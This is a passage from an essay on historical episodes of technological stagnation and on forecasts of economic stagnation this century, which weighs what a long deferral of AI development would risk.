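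The sociologist Jack Goldstone uses the term efflorescence for a fairly sudden rise in population, output and trade, usually with new institutions and a flourishing culture, that levels off after some generations. One of his examples is the Dutch Golden Age of the seventeenth century. In *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history* (2002), he argues that Western growth since 1800 is unusual because it has rested on engines that ran on fossil fuels, experimental science applied to production, and many craftsmen and entrepreneurs who understood basic mechanics. He thinks this combination developed only in Britain and was unlikely to develop anywhere else. In *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?* (2015), he dates the sustained acceleration in British income per person to between 1700 and 1900.

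Ancient Greece had an earlier period of growth. According to A Happier World, a video series that summarizes MacAskill's book, Greek houses grew larger and people lived longer between 800 and 300 BC. Growth then levelled off for centuries, as first Macedonia and then Rome took over the city states. Science kept advancing well after living standards stopped rising, since Archimedes and Eratosthenes did their work after 300 BC.

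If modern growth is another efflorescence, a temporary burst like those in past societies, it will probably fade whether or not anyone holds back AI. It may last longer if Goldstone is right about its causes, and halting AI would leave all of those causes in place.

The table lists four later or better-documented cases. Historians dispute most of the entries in the second column.

| Society | What slowed or stopped | When | What ended it |
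|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic world | Scientific writing | From some time between the eleventh and fourteenth centuries | Adoption of European science from the nineteenth century |
| China | Major inventions | From about 1300 | Military defeat from 1842, then industrialization in the twentieth century |
| Japan | Most foreign contact, and the development of firearms | 1630s to 1850s | The arrival of American warships |
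| Tasmania | Bone tools, and perhaps fishing | From about 8,000 years ago | British colonization from 1803 |

### Science in the Islamic world

Science in the Islamic world was probably the most advanced anywhere from the eighth century to the fourteenth. Historians disagree about whether, when and why it declined. Chaney (2023), in *Religion and the Rise and Fall of Islamic Science*, tried to measure the decline by counting authors, using records of 42,748 of them from library catalogues and biographical dictionaries. He estimates that the roughly 32,000 who died between 800 and 1500 make up 40% of everyone who wrote in the region during that time.

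Scientists fell from about 3.9% of authors who died before 1000 to 3.0% of those who died in the thirteenth century and 1.7% of those who died in the fifteenth. Writers also turned to explaining older books. In a seventeenth-century catalogue of more than 10,000 works, commentaries make up under 10% of the works written before 1000 and over 30% of those from the fifteenth century.

Chaney blames a change in who held power. Early Muslim states relied on secular officials, who supported astronomy and mathematics partly because their work required both. From the eleventh century, rulers relied more on conservative religious scholars, many of whom taught in madrasas (colleges of Islamic law). The share of authors with a title indicating religious authority rose from about 1% in the tenth century to 46% in the fifteenth. The religious scholars gained salaries and control over education, and they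 had reason to discourage studies that weakened their authority. This is close to the institutional sclerosis that Olson described.

The main rival explanation is invasion, by the Mongols in the east and by Christian armies in the west. Chaney replies that science in the east began to decline more than a century before the Mongols arrived. In the west, it held up under Christian attack and declined only after the new religious institutions spread there.

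Chaney's evidence on timing is weaker than this suggests. In the biographical dictionaries alone, the fall becomes statistically significant only in the thirteenth century, and in the library catalogues only in the fourteenth, after the Mongols sacked Baghdad in 1258. The combined data show an earlier fall partly because authors from Islamic Spain, few of whom were scientists, make up a growing share of the sample. Chaney does find an eleventh-century fall among authors who died in the east. The evidence from Spain is thin, because his Spanish source has only about 40 authors from the fifteenth century. None of them was a scientist, but even the previous century's rate would predict fewer than one. The Mongols could therefore have contributed more than Chaney allows, though he accepts that they may have made the decline worse.

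The historian George Saliba rejects the idea of a medieval decline. He points to astronomers who kept correcting the Greek astronomer Ptolemy's model of the heavens. Their mathematical devices later reached Renaissance Europe, and perhaps Copernicus, according to a review of Saliba's book in the history of science magazine Distillations. One of the most accomplished, Ibn al-Shatir, worked in fourteenth-century Damascus, when Chaney's count of authors was already falling. That count doesn't measure the quality of the authors' work, so Saliba and Chaney could both be right. Fewer people may have done science while the best of them still made discoveries.

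Contact with Europe eventually led the Ottoman and Egyptian governments to found technical schools and send students abroad in the nineteenth century, but catching up took much longer. Chaney's *Islam and human capital formation* cites a survey in which 46 mainly Muslim countries produced only 1.17% of the world's scientific literature between 1997 and 2007.

### China after the Song dynasty

Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), the Chinese used gunpowder weapons, movable type, the magnetic compass and paper money. Later dynasties produced fewer inventions of comparable importance. One possible cause is the Mongol conquest. In Kremer's population series, China shrinks from 115 million people in 1200 to 86 million in 1300. Another possible cause is the examination system for government posts, which drew talented people to classical literature instead of science. The historian Mark Elvin proposed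 a third, the "high-level equilibrium trap", in which Chinese farming was already so productive for its time, and labour so cheap, that labour-saving machines did not pay.

Political unity may also have mattered, because one court could stop a project for the whole country. Between 1405 and 1433, the admiral Zheng He led huge fleets as far as East Africa. The Ming court then ended the voyages, and for long periods it restricted private overseas trade as well. When the king of Portugal turned Columbus down, Columbus could
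find a sponsor in Spain. A worldwide ban on AI would put every country in China's position, since a researcher refused by one government could not turn to another. However, the Ming court ended the voyages because they were expensive and China faced enemies in the north, not because it thought ocean-going ships were too dangerous to build.

Whether China stagnated depends on the measure. Its population grew from 140 million in 1650 to more than 400 million in 1850, as farmers adopted American crops and worked their land more intensively. By Kremer's measure this was technological progress, although most people did not become much richer. Since the 1990s, Goldstone and other historians have argued that China remained a leading manufacturing power and that its economy fell behind Europe's only around 1800. If they are right, much of China's apparent stagnation comes from comparing it with Britain's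 extraordinary acceleration. Patrick O'Brien reviewed the dispute in *Ten Years of Debate on the Origins of the Great Divergence*, published in Reviews in History.

Britain defeated China in the First Opium War in 1842, which exposed the gap in military technology. Foreign contact ended China's relative isolation, but decades of rebellion, foreign invasion and civil war followed. Sustained rapid growth began only in the late 1970s, more than a century later.

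### Tokugawa Japan and the gun

Japan's closure is the nearest historical parallel to deliberately postponing a technology. In the 1630s, the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who had ended more than a century of civil war, forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and expelled the Portuguese. The shoguns wanted to keep out Christianity and stop regional lords from gaining wealth and allies overseas. They still allowed limited trade with the Dutch, Chinese, Koreans and others.

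Firearms are the best-known technology in Japan's case. In 1543, Portuguese traders demonstrated matchlock muskets on the island of Tanegashima. The local lord bought two and told a swordsmith to copy them, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from Japan's ministry of transport and tourism (MLIT). Within a few decades, Japanese armies were using guns on a large scale, and gunsmiths had devised a cover that let soldiers fire them in the rain.

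Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) argued that the Japanese chose to abandon guns and return to the sword. Kirkus Reviews (1979) summarized his account as history's one successful case of "turning back the clock", which lasted from 1637 until the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853. Perrin took this as proof that a society can control its technology.

Historians have since questioned whether the Japanese gave up guns at all. Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* contrasts the popular English-language account with the findings of Japanese historians. Villagers kept guns and used them to scare or kill animals that damaged crops. Gunsmiths continued to supply the shogunate, but guns largely stopped improving as weapons.

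Peace alone can explain why firearms stagnated under Japan's shogunate, since rulers who are not at war have little reason to pay for better weapons. Alexander Astroth, quoted in lupusyonderboy's blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (2021), argues instead that the shogunate deliberately ended innovation in firearms. The shogunate did restrict who could make and own them, but because the restrictions coincided with peace, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. In *A Giant Step Back* (Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, 1979), a reviewer doubted that the example of a feudal, closed country in a long peace could prove Perrin's general claim.

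Other kinds of knowledge kept advancing in Japan. The mathematician Seki Takakazu worked with determinants in the 1680s, at about the same time as Leibniz. In 1804 the surgeon Hanaoka Seishū removed a breast tumour from a patient under general anaesthesia, more than 40 years before the demonstration of ether in Boston. Isolation limited the knowledge leaving Japan as well as the knowledge entering it, so few people elsewhere could learn from his method.

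Japan's case suggests that a government without serious military rivals can hold a weapon at roughly the same level for two centuries while research in other fields continues. Japan lost that freedom as soon as a rival with better weapons appeared. Perry's ships forced it to open its ports, and in 1868 a new government took power and began importing foreign machines and expertise. By 1905, Japan had defeated Russia in a major war. It could catch up that quickly because other countries had continued to advance and could sell or teach what they knew.

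### Tasmania and the loss of skills

People reached Tasmania on foot about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas covered the land bridge and cut them off from Australia. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that the Tasmanians lost skills as well as failing to invent new ones. At one site, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by three to one 7,000 years ago and by 15 to one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools vanished from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappeared at around the same time, although fish had probably supplied about a fifth of the meat in the Tasmanians' diet.

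Henrich's model explains how a society could lose a skill without anyone becoming less intelligent. Each generation tries to copy its most skilled member, such as the best maker of fishing nets. Most learners end up worse than their teacher, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the best learner becomes the next generation's teacher. A large population has so many learners that somebody will probably match or surpass the teacher. In a small population, perhaps nobody does, and the skill declines a little each time this happens.

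In the equation, N is the number of people in the pool of learners. The parameter α (alpha) is the amount by which a typical copy falls short of the teacher, and β (beta) measures how much the copies vary. This β has nothing to do with the one in the idea production function. Then:

change in average skill per generation = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

The term −α is the loss from imperfect copying. The other term is the gain from being able to choose the best of N people. It depends on the natural logarithm of N, so each tenfold increase in population adds the same amount. Skill holds steady when the two terms cancel, which happens at a critical population of:

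N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

Harder skills have a higher ratio of α to β. At a ratio of 7, the critical population is about 620 people, and at a ratio of 9 it is about 4,500. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians, leaves out children and older people, and assumes that men and women learned different skills, which leaves about 800 people who could learn each skill. The easier skill would therefore improve, while the harder one would decay until people replaced it with something simpler. This fits the archaeological finding that Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat better as bone tools disappeared.

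Other researchers had suggested that the Tasmanians dropped tools that were not worth making in their climate. Henrich compares them with the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a colder but otherwise similar place. The Fuegians hunted with bows, nets and barbed spears, fished, and travelled in sewn bark canoes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and remained in contact with larger groups to the north.

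### Objections to the model and the archaeology

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) dispute Henrich's central assumption that people copy the most skilled. Children in many small societies learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where children learn only from their parents, the effect of population size disappears. A shrinking group could also maintain a difficult skill by practising more.

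Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, answer that people usually learn from a parent first and later copy someone more successful. Henrich's original paper already included this mixture. If only some people copy the best, skills change more slowly, but the population needed to maintain them stays the same. That result depends on the generous assumption in his equation that people who copy their parents lose no skill on average. If they lost as much as people who copy experts, a population that learned mostly from parents would have to be larger to keep its skills.

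*Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* discusses another weak point in Henrich's argument, raised earlier by R. Alexander Bentley and Michael O'Brien. Henrich assumes that exceptional performers are fairly common. If skill follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, they are rarer, so a larger population helps less.

The archaeological objections are more damaging to the Tasmanian case. Vaesen and colleagues write that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to produce by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Afterwards the Tasmanians still made woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and shell necklaces, all of which are harder to make. If a lack of skilled teachers had caused the loss, the harder crafts should have disappeared first.

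The evidence for other losses is mixed. Fish bones disappear from the sites, but Henrich reports a suggestion that the earlier bones came from seals' stomachs. Kremer and others have repeated the claim that the Tasmanians could not make fire, but Taylor, in *The polemics of making fire in Tasmania*, traces it to a few ambiguous historical sources and finds no archaeological evidence that could settle it.

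Tests in other societies also give mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex tools, and only two supported an effect of population size. *Expanding the causal menu* reviews research in which the risk of food shortages predicts the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools better than population size does. Henrich and colleagues object that these studies counted only the members of each group, although people also learn from neighbouring groups.

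The effect looks stronger among farmers. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) studied 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger groups had more tools, and that their tools were more complex. Results from laboratory experiments also conflict. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which larger groups preserved or improved skills better. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, volunteers' paper planes improved over successive generations only if each person learned from a single predecessor. Those who could study two or four predecessors may have had too much to remember.

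The model is a plausible account of how an isolated group of a few thousand people could lose a craft, but Tasmania is weak evidence for it. British colonists ended the island's isolation in 1803, and within about 30 years violence and disease had killed most of the Aboriginal population, though their descendants live there today.

### Kremer's comparison of isolated regions

Rising seas at the end of the ice age separated five regions of very different sizes, and Kremer used this to test whether larger populations invent more. If they do, and the regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger regions should have advanced faster after losing contact. By 1500, the larger a region's land area, the more advanced its technology was.

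| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Technology around 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 | The most advanced |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 | Farming, cities and elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering with many specialized tools |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | Hunting and gathering with few tools |
| Flinders Island | Smaller still | 0 | No surviving population |

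If technology were unrelated to initial population, Kremer calculates, the four inhabited regions would rank in the same order on both by chance only once in 24 times. Including Flinders Island makes the odds one in 120. The islanders there died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them, which he thinks may mean they had lost technology. *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, a Discover article by the geographer Jared Diamond that Kremer cites, describes a strait only 14 miles wide between Tasmania and the islands near Flinders. Why the Flinders Islanders died out is unknown, and a group that small could have died out from drought or disease without forgetting any skills.

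Kremer's odds assume that every ranking of the regions would be equally likely if population had no effect. But a larger landmass also contains more plants and animals that people can domesticate, and farming supports cities and specialists. Land area could therefore predict technology even if the number of inventors made little difference. Five regions are too few to separate these explanations. When Kremer fitted his model to the population density of Europe, Asia and Africa, it also predicted a density in the Americas about a sixth of the one he had estimated.

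### How far the comparison reaches

None of these societies postponed a technology in order to make it safe first. The Ming court stopped ocean voyages and the shoguns restricted guns, but neither was waiting for research to be completed or had set a condition for resuming. The cases therefore cannot show whether deliberately postponing one technology for a time would slow the others. They are better evidence about entrenched elites and about rulers who can restrict a technology because they have no rivals.

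All four cases were also regional. While science declined in Baghdad, scholars in Europe were translating Arabic books and building on them. When Japan wanted railways, it could hire British engineers. If the whole world stagnated, no society could import knowledge from a more advanced one or be shocked into reform by a stronger rival. One advantage would be that no foreign power could use superior technology to conquer a stagnant society.

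We also can't learn much from these histories about how stagnation ends without outside intervention. Britain industrialized around 1800, and within about 60 years Britain or another Western country had extended its power to Tasmania, China and Japan. Any of these societies might have revived on its own a century or two later. China had already had several periods of rapid growth.

A modern civilization would start from a far stronger position. Chaney's data contain 963 scientists who died over seven centuries, whereas millions of people do research today. The Tasmanians had to keep everything in memory, but printed books and digital copies now make written knowledge much less likely to disappear. Scientists also have established methods for checking one another's results.

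Practical skills are harder to store, as the delays at the Vogtle reactors showed. In Henrich's model, the outcome depends on how many people learn a particular skill, and that number can be small in a highly specialized economy even when the population is large. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* reaches a similar conclusion from another model, in which dividing into specialized groups can increase what a society knows but also make it more likely to lose some of that knowledge.

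## How likely is stagnation, and how long would it last?

The historical cases are too few, and too unlike the modern world, to yield a probability of stagnation. People who have estimated one rely on growth models, surveys of economists and their own judgement. Their estimates for this century range from 1% to about 40%, mainly because they disagree about how soon transformative AI will arrive and how slow growth must be to count as stagnation.

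### MacAskill's 35%

The best-known estimate is in What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, where MacAskill divides the possible futures up to 2100 into four paths.

| Path | What happens to the world economy | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | It grows more slowly than in the past century, tending towards stagnation | 35% |
| Acceleration | It grows faster than before, perhaps because of AI | 30% |
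| Continuation | It keeps growing by 2–4% a year | 25% |
| Catastrophe | A global disaster kills billions of people | 10% |

MacAskill called the uncertainty in these numbers extraordinary. He accepted that a reasonable person could hold very different views, and he expected to disagree with several of his own figures by the time the book was published.

MacAskill bases his argument on falling research productivity and falling birth rates. He estimates that research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800, yet technology advances no faster than it did then. A shrinking population could not repeat that increase. In a passage that Schliesser quotes, MacAskill asks readers to imagine that only Switzerland invented new technologies. He thinks a shrinking humanity would eventually be in that position, and the remaining discoveries would be harder to make.

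Schliesser objects that MacAskill overlooks how much the world would gain by educating everyone to Swiss standards. The gain would come only once, but extending that education to billions of people would take many decades, and a forecast that stops in 2100 should give those decades a lot of weight.

MacAskill's stagnation path also includes much more than stagnation in the strict sense. His growth rates are for total output, which depends on population as well as output per person. The UN's central projection implies that world population will grow by about 0.3% a year on average until 2100. If output per person grew by 1% a year, total output would grow by about 1.3%, below MacAskill's range of 2–4%. Yet people in 2100 would still be about twice as rich as people today. His 35% is therefore the chance that growth slows noticeably, and the chance that technology nearly stops advancing by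 2100 must be lower.

### A forecast of 5%

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in 2022 that a 35% chance of stagnation this century was far too high and put it at 5%. The combined forecast of five members of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, was also 5%, with individual answers ranging from 1% to 10%. Lifland was one of the five, so the group's forecast is not an independent check on his own. Forecasters also earn their records mostly on questions resolved within a few months or years, so those records are weak evidence of skill at predicting the rest of a century.

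Lifland traced much of the disagreement to AI. He assumed that stagnation would not happen if transformative AI arrived, and worked out how likely each of them must think stagnation is without it. MacAskill had not stated a probability for transformative AI, so Lifland inferred one by adding the 30% MacAskill gave to acceleration and the 3% he gave to AI systems taking control of civilization against human wishes. The total of 33% leaves 67% for futures without transformative AI. If MacAskill's 35% chance of stagnation falls entirely within that 67%, the chance of stagnation without transformative AI is 35 ÷ 67, or about 52%.

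| | MacAskill | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of transformative AI by 2100 | 33% | 80% |
| Chance of no transformative AI by 2100 | 67% | 20% |
| Chance of stagnation if it does not arrive | 52% | 25% |
| Overall chance of stagnation | 35% | 5% |

MacAskill's overall estimate is seven times Lifland's. Their different expectations about AI account for a factor of about 3.4 (67% against 20%), and their different estimates of the chance of stagnation without AI account for a factor of about 2.1 (52% against 25%). If MacAskill had shared Lifland's expectations about AI and kept his other views, his overall figure would have been about 10%.

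The 52% slightly understates MacAskill's pessimism, because the futures without transformative AI include some in which billions of people die. Among futures with neither AI-driven growth nor a catastrophe, he gave stagnation 35 points and continued growth 25, which makes stagnation 58% likely.

Lifland's lower figure for a world without AI is partly due to other technologies. He thought human cloning and genetic enhancement were already feasible or nearly so, and held back mainly by taboos. If growth faltered, some country would have a strong incentive to try them, since it might become a world power by raising a generation of exceptional researchers. He also suspected that official statistics miss much of the recent progress in software and online services.

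### What the two forecasts imply for deferral

The overall estimates largely measure how likely AI is to arrive in time to prevent stagnation. A government deciding whether to defer AI until 2100 would want to know what happens without it, so the conditional estimates of 52% and 25% are more relevant.

The overall estimates can serve as a rough baseline for a world that doesn't defer, although they already allow for some possibility of a halt. Measured against that baseline, deferral adds 17 percentage points of risk on MacAskill's figures (52 minus 35) and 20 on Lifland's (25 minus 5). In 2022 they would therefore have agreed fairly closely on how much stagnation risk a deferral until 2100 would add, even though their overall estimates are far apart.

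This calculation does not apply to a short pause. After a 20-year halt beginning in 2026, AI developers would still have more than 50 years to produce transformative AI before 2100.

Even for a long deferral, the conditional estimates can mislead, because they depend on why forecasters imagine the world would lack transformative AI in 2100. In 2022, the obvious possibilities were that AI proved much harder than expected, that computer chips stopped improving, or that the economy became too weak to pay for the research. In several of these futures, AI fails as part of a wider failure of technology, whereas a world that refused AI would have stopped a technology that worked.

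An invented example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose that in half of the futures without AI, research has failed in every field, and 80% of those futures stagnate. In the other half, only AI proved impossible and the rest of science stayed healthy, and 24% stagnate. The average is 52%, which is MacAskill's figure. But a society with healthy science that chose to stop AI would resemble the second group, so its chance of stagnation would be closer to 24%.

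Banning AI could also be worse than finding that AI can't be built, because the ban might spread to other research, including cloning and genetic enhancement, which Lifland expects at least one country to try.

On the other hand, people who had refused AI could change their minds. They would know that a possible remedy existed, and slow growth would give them more reason to use it. Whether 25% and 52% are too high or too low for a world that postpones AI therefore depends on how broad the ban is and how easily governments can lift it. Neither MacAskill nor Lifland estimated the chance of stagnation for such a world.

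### How long stagnation would last

MacAskill argues that the expected length of stagnation, meaning the average of the possible lengths weighted by their probabilities, is more than 1,000 years. He addresses a reader who thinks there is a 90% chance that it would last only a couple of centuries and a 10% chance that it would last 10,000 years. The expected length is then:

(0.9 × 200) + (0.1 × 10,000) = 180 + 1,000 = 1,180 years

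About 85% of this total comes from the unlikely case of a 10,000-year stagnation. If the chance of that case were 1% instead of 10%, the expected length would be about 300 years. The 10% is assumed for the sake of argument, so the conclusion depends on whether MacAskill can show that very long stagnation is at least that likely.

He accepts that there is good reason to expect a shorter stagnation. A single country that restarted technological progress would end stagnation for everyone, and if the world contained many societies with different and changing cultures, at least one would probably restart progress.

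MacAskill's first reason for doubt is that the world may not stay so diverse. Suppose ten societies each have an independent 5% chance per century of restarting progress. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given century is about 40%, and the average wait for the first success is about 250 years. If all ten share one culture and therefore succeed or fail together, the chance falls to 5% per century and the average wait rises to 2,000 years. He thinks people already live to a significant extent in a single global culture, and he adds that a world government could be especially hostile to science.

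Population decline would make it harder to restart progress, because a society that tried would have fewer people to do the research and so would have to be even more unusual to succeed. Repeated global catastrophes could also interrupt each recovery.

Lifland put the expected length of stagnation at 600 years, with less than a 2% chance of 10,000 years or more. If 2% of stagnations lasted 10,000 years, they would contribute 200 years to his average, and the other 98% would have to average about 400 years, twice as long as the ordinary case in MacAskill's example. The two therefore agree that stagnation would probably last for centuries, and disagree mostly about the small chance that it would last for many millennia.

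Lifland thought culture was still quite varied. For a shared culture to cause a very long stagnation, it would have to become uniform and stay uniform for thousands of years, which he considered less than 5% likely. He doubted that a world government could arise or survive without transformative technology, because under stagnation it would not gain better tools for enforcing uniformity. He did not consider population decline an independent reason to expect a very long stagnation, because if the world stayed even somewhat diverse, a few high-fertility cultures would come to make up most of its people.

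He thought repeated catastrophes were the most plausible cause of a very long stagnation. But he thought the sensible response was to prevent catastrophes and prepare to rebuild after them, for instance by constructing refuges. Speeding up technology beforehand would help less if a disaster was going to interrupt it.

Lifland considered whether all cultures would drift into the same lasting hostility to technology. A worldwide ban on AI changes this argument about uniformity, because it would deliberately make countries alike in their AI policy while leaving them free to differ in other respects. While the ban lasted, countries couldn't use AI to escape stagnation, but they could still escape by other means unless the governments enforcing the ban blocked those too.

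### The tenfold difference in extinction risk

Lifland concluded that MacAskill overestimates the extinction risk from stagnation by a factor of about 10. He multiplied the sevenfold difference in their probabilities of stagnation by a roughly 1.5-fold difference in its expected length. In earlier drafts, these differences were tenfold and 2.5-fold, which gave a factor of 25. He lowered both after discussions persuaded him that the book's evidence was better than he had thought. Because the result changed so much between drafts, it is only a rough measure of how much the two disagree.

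Multiplying in this way also assumes that a stagnation lasting twice as long is twice as dangerous, which is roughly true only while the total risk is small. Suppose a stagnant civilization has a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe each year. The chance of a catastrophe is about 18% over 200 years and more than 99.9% over 10,000 years. The second period is 50 times as long but only about five and a half times as dangerous, because later years add to the total risk only if a catastrophe hasn't already happened.

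At that level of risk, using the expected length gives far too much weight to the very long stagnations that MacAskill and Lifland disagree about. The chance of entering a stagnation that lasts a few centuries matters more. If the yearly risk were a thousand times smaller, multiplying it by the expected length would be nearly exact, and the 10,000-year cases would again account for most of the danger.

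### Surveys of economists

Economists have approached the question indirectly, by forecasting growth. In a survey published in 2018, Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus asked experts nominated by other specialists to forecast the average annual growth of world output per person until 2100. Each expert gave a median and four other percentiles. The combined answers fit a bell curve with a mean of 2.06% and a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points.

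That curve implies a probability for any growth threshold. The table lists four thresholds with their probabilities and shows how each growth rate would affect incomes over 75 years.

| Average annual growth of output per person | Output per person after 75 years, as a multiple of today's | Chance that growth is lower than this |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 3.1 | 31% |
| 1.0% | 2.1 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 8% |
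| 0% | 1.0 | 3% |

The estimated probability of stagnation depends heavily on how it is defined. The same experts' forecasts imply a 31% chance if the term includes a world in which incomes triple, but a 3% chance if it is limited to one in which incomes don't rise at all.

Averages also don't show when growth happens. If growth started at 2.5% a year and fell steadily to 0.5% by 2100, it would average 1.5%, even though progress had almost stopped by the end. Output per person can also rise without new technology, because poor countries can grow for decades by adopting what rich countries already use. Average world growth could therefore stay fairly high long after new inventions had become rare.

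Tom Davidson reviewed the survey in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder of research on AI risk. He noted that the experts rated their own expertise on the question at only 6 out of 10 on average. They received growth figures for the twentieth century, but nothing about the longer history of growth or what advanced AI might do. Research on expert judgement shows that people's ranges are usually too narrow, so both very slow and very fast growth may be more likely than the curve shows.

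The survey works reasonably well as a forecast for a world without transformative AI, because it did not prompt its experts to consider such AI and hardly any of them seem to have expected the growth it could bring. Read this way, the survey's 31% chance of growth below 1.5% is close to Lifland's conditional estimate of 25%.

### Statistical forecasts over a century or more

The econometricians Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson rely on data instead of opinion. Their method filters out recessions and booms to find the slower movements in output per person since about 1900. It covers many countries at once, and allows for the tendency of poor countries to catch up with rich ones. In its simplest form, as Davidson explains in his report for Open Philanthropy, the model is:

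growth in year t = μ + u_t

Here μ (mu) is a constant long-run growth rate, and u_t is a deviation that can last for decades but averages zero over the long run. Models of this kind predict average growth of about 2% a year until 2100, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. That implies a 16% chance of average growth below 1% a year, almost the same as in the survey. This agreement provides less support than it appears to, because both estimates are based on the same century of data.

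Davidson criticizes these models for ruling out explosive growth in advance. They also can't represent permanent stagnation, because growth can stay low for a long time but its expected value always returns to μ, the constant long-run rate. If the idea production function is right and research effort stops rising, growth instead fades towards zero and doesn't recover.

Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, needed projections spanning centuries to estimate the damage from carbon emissions. Its researchers began with the growth paths from Müller, Stock and Watson. An appendix to *The Social Cost of Carbon*, the study that presents the projections, notes that these paths become extremely spread out 100 to 300 years from now and describes how the researchers censored the data to limit the extremes.

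The spread is wide because small differences in annual growth compound. Over 280 years, growth of 0.5% a year makes people about four times as rich, while growth of 2% makes them about 256 times as rich. Limiting the extremes is reasonable for climate policy, where a few absurdly rich or poor futures could dominate the result. But centuries of unbroken decline would be among those extremes, so the projections are least informative about the futures that matter most for debates about very long deferral.

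### Davidson's 40%

In the same report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson gave his own probabilities for the growth of world output per person during the rest of the century.

| Outcome | Definition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth | More than 30% a year for over a decade, starting before 2100 | about 30% |
| Large increase | More than 5% a year for over two decades, but never explosive | about 8% |
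| Continued growth | An average of 1.5–5% a year | about 25% |
| Slow growth | An average below 1.5% a year | about 40% |

The figures add up to slightly more than 100% because he rounded them. He did not consider them at all robust, and wrote that on another day his figure for explosive growth might be as low as 15% or as high as 60%.

Davidson gave a 45% chance that by 2080 developers would build a "virtual worker", AI able to do any task that a top-quality person could do remotely. He thought slow growth was 65% likely in the remaining 55% of cases. Multiplying 55% by 65% gives about 36%, so almost all of his overall 40% probability of slow growth comes from futures without such AI by 2080.

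His 65% estimate rests mainly on his confidence in models like the idea production function. He gave those models about 75% weight as an explanation of modern growth, then lowered the figure to allow for help from less advanced AI. There are now four estimates of slow growth in a world without transformative AI.

| Estimate | What counts | Chance without transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, 2022 | Growth of world output slows, without a catastrophe | 25% |
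| Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018 | Output per person grows by less than 1.5% a year | 31% |
| MacAskill, 2022 | World output grows more slowly than 2–4% a year | 52% |
| Davidson, 2021 | Output per person grows by less than 1.5% a year | 65% |

Differences in definition explain little of this range. With population growing by 0.3% a year, Davidson's threshold corresponds to growth in total output of about 1.8%. This is slightly stricter than MacAskill's threshold, yet Davidson's estimate is higher. The forecasters differ mainly in how much they trust the theory. Economists who extrapolate from the twentieth century expect growth to continue at about 2%. Davidson and MacAskill think growth continued only because research effort kept multiplying, and that this cannot last without AI.

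The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) describes Davidson's report as useful as a thought experiment but limited in its methods. The criticism targets the forecast of explosive growth, but it also applies to the forecast of slow growth, since Davidson derived both from the same family of models.

None of the four estimates is for stagnation in the strict sense. The closest is the survey's 8% chance that growth averages less than 0.5% a year. A forecaster who shared Davidson's confidence in the idea production function would put that chance higher, especially for the last decades of the century.

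### MacAskill's change of mind

In August 2022, MacAskill told the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours that if AI automated research, people alive today might see the equivalent of thousands of years of technological advance. At the time, he still considered stagnation more likely.

By 2025 he had changed his mind. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, followed by at least a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. He now worries that progress will be too fast, because laboratories may speed up tenfold but parliaments, courts and voters will not. He recommends slowing the process down and suggests that economic growth of about 10% a year would be a good pace.

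He gave several reasons. In 2017 he had reasoned that growth had been steady for a century and would probably stay steady. Since then, he had informally compared that approach with forecasts based on the details of how a technology works, and the detailed forecasts did better on the spread of COVID-19, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI. AI models were also doing well on tests of machine-learning research, the skill they would need to improve themselves. Finally, investment in AI was rising from a tiny share of the economy to a large one. An increase on that scale can happen only once, so the next five to ten years were unusually likely to bring a breakthrough.

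MacAskill acknowledged that superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, did not share his new views. He also acknowledged that his comparison of the two approaches was informal. Such a comparison can mislead, because it is easy to remember the successful predictions of people one knows.

### The estimates in late 2026

Later forecasts have moved in the same direction. In November 2026, the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, reported that all its authors expect AI to become able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in April and May 2026 was much more cautious. Assuming that AI will outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation this century, the median expert expected this to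 happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, still about half a century before 2100.

The 33% chance of transformative AI by 2100 that Lifland inferred for MacAskill is therefore out of date, and so is the 35% chance of stagnation that depended on it. Davidson's 45% chance of a virtual worker by 2080 also looks too low. The table shows how the overall chance of stagnation changes if only the AI forecast is updated.

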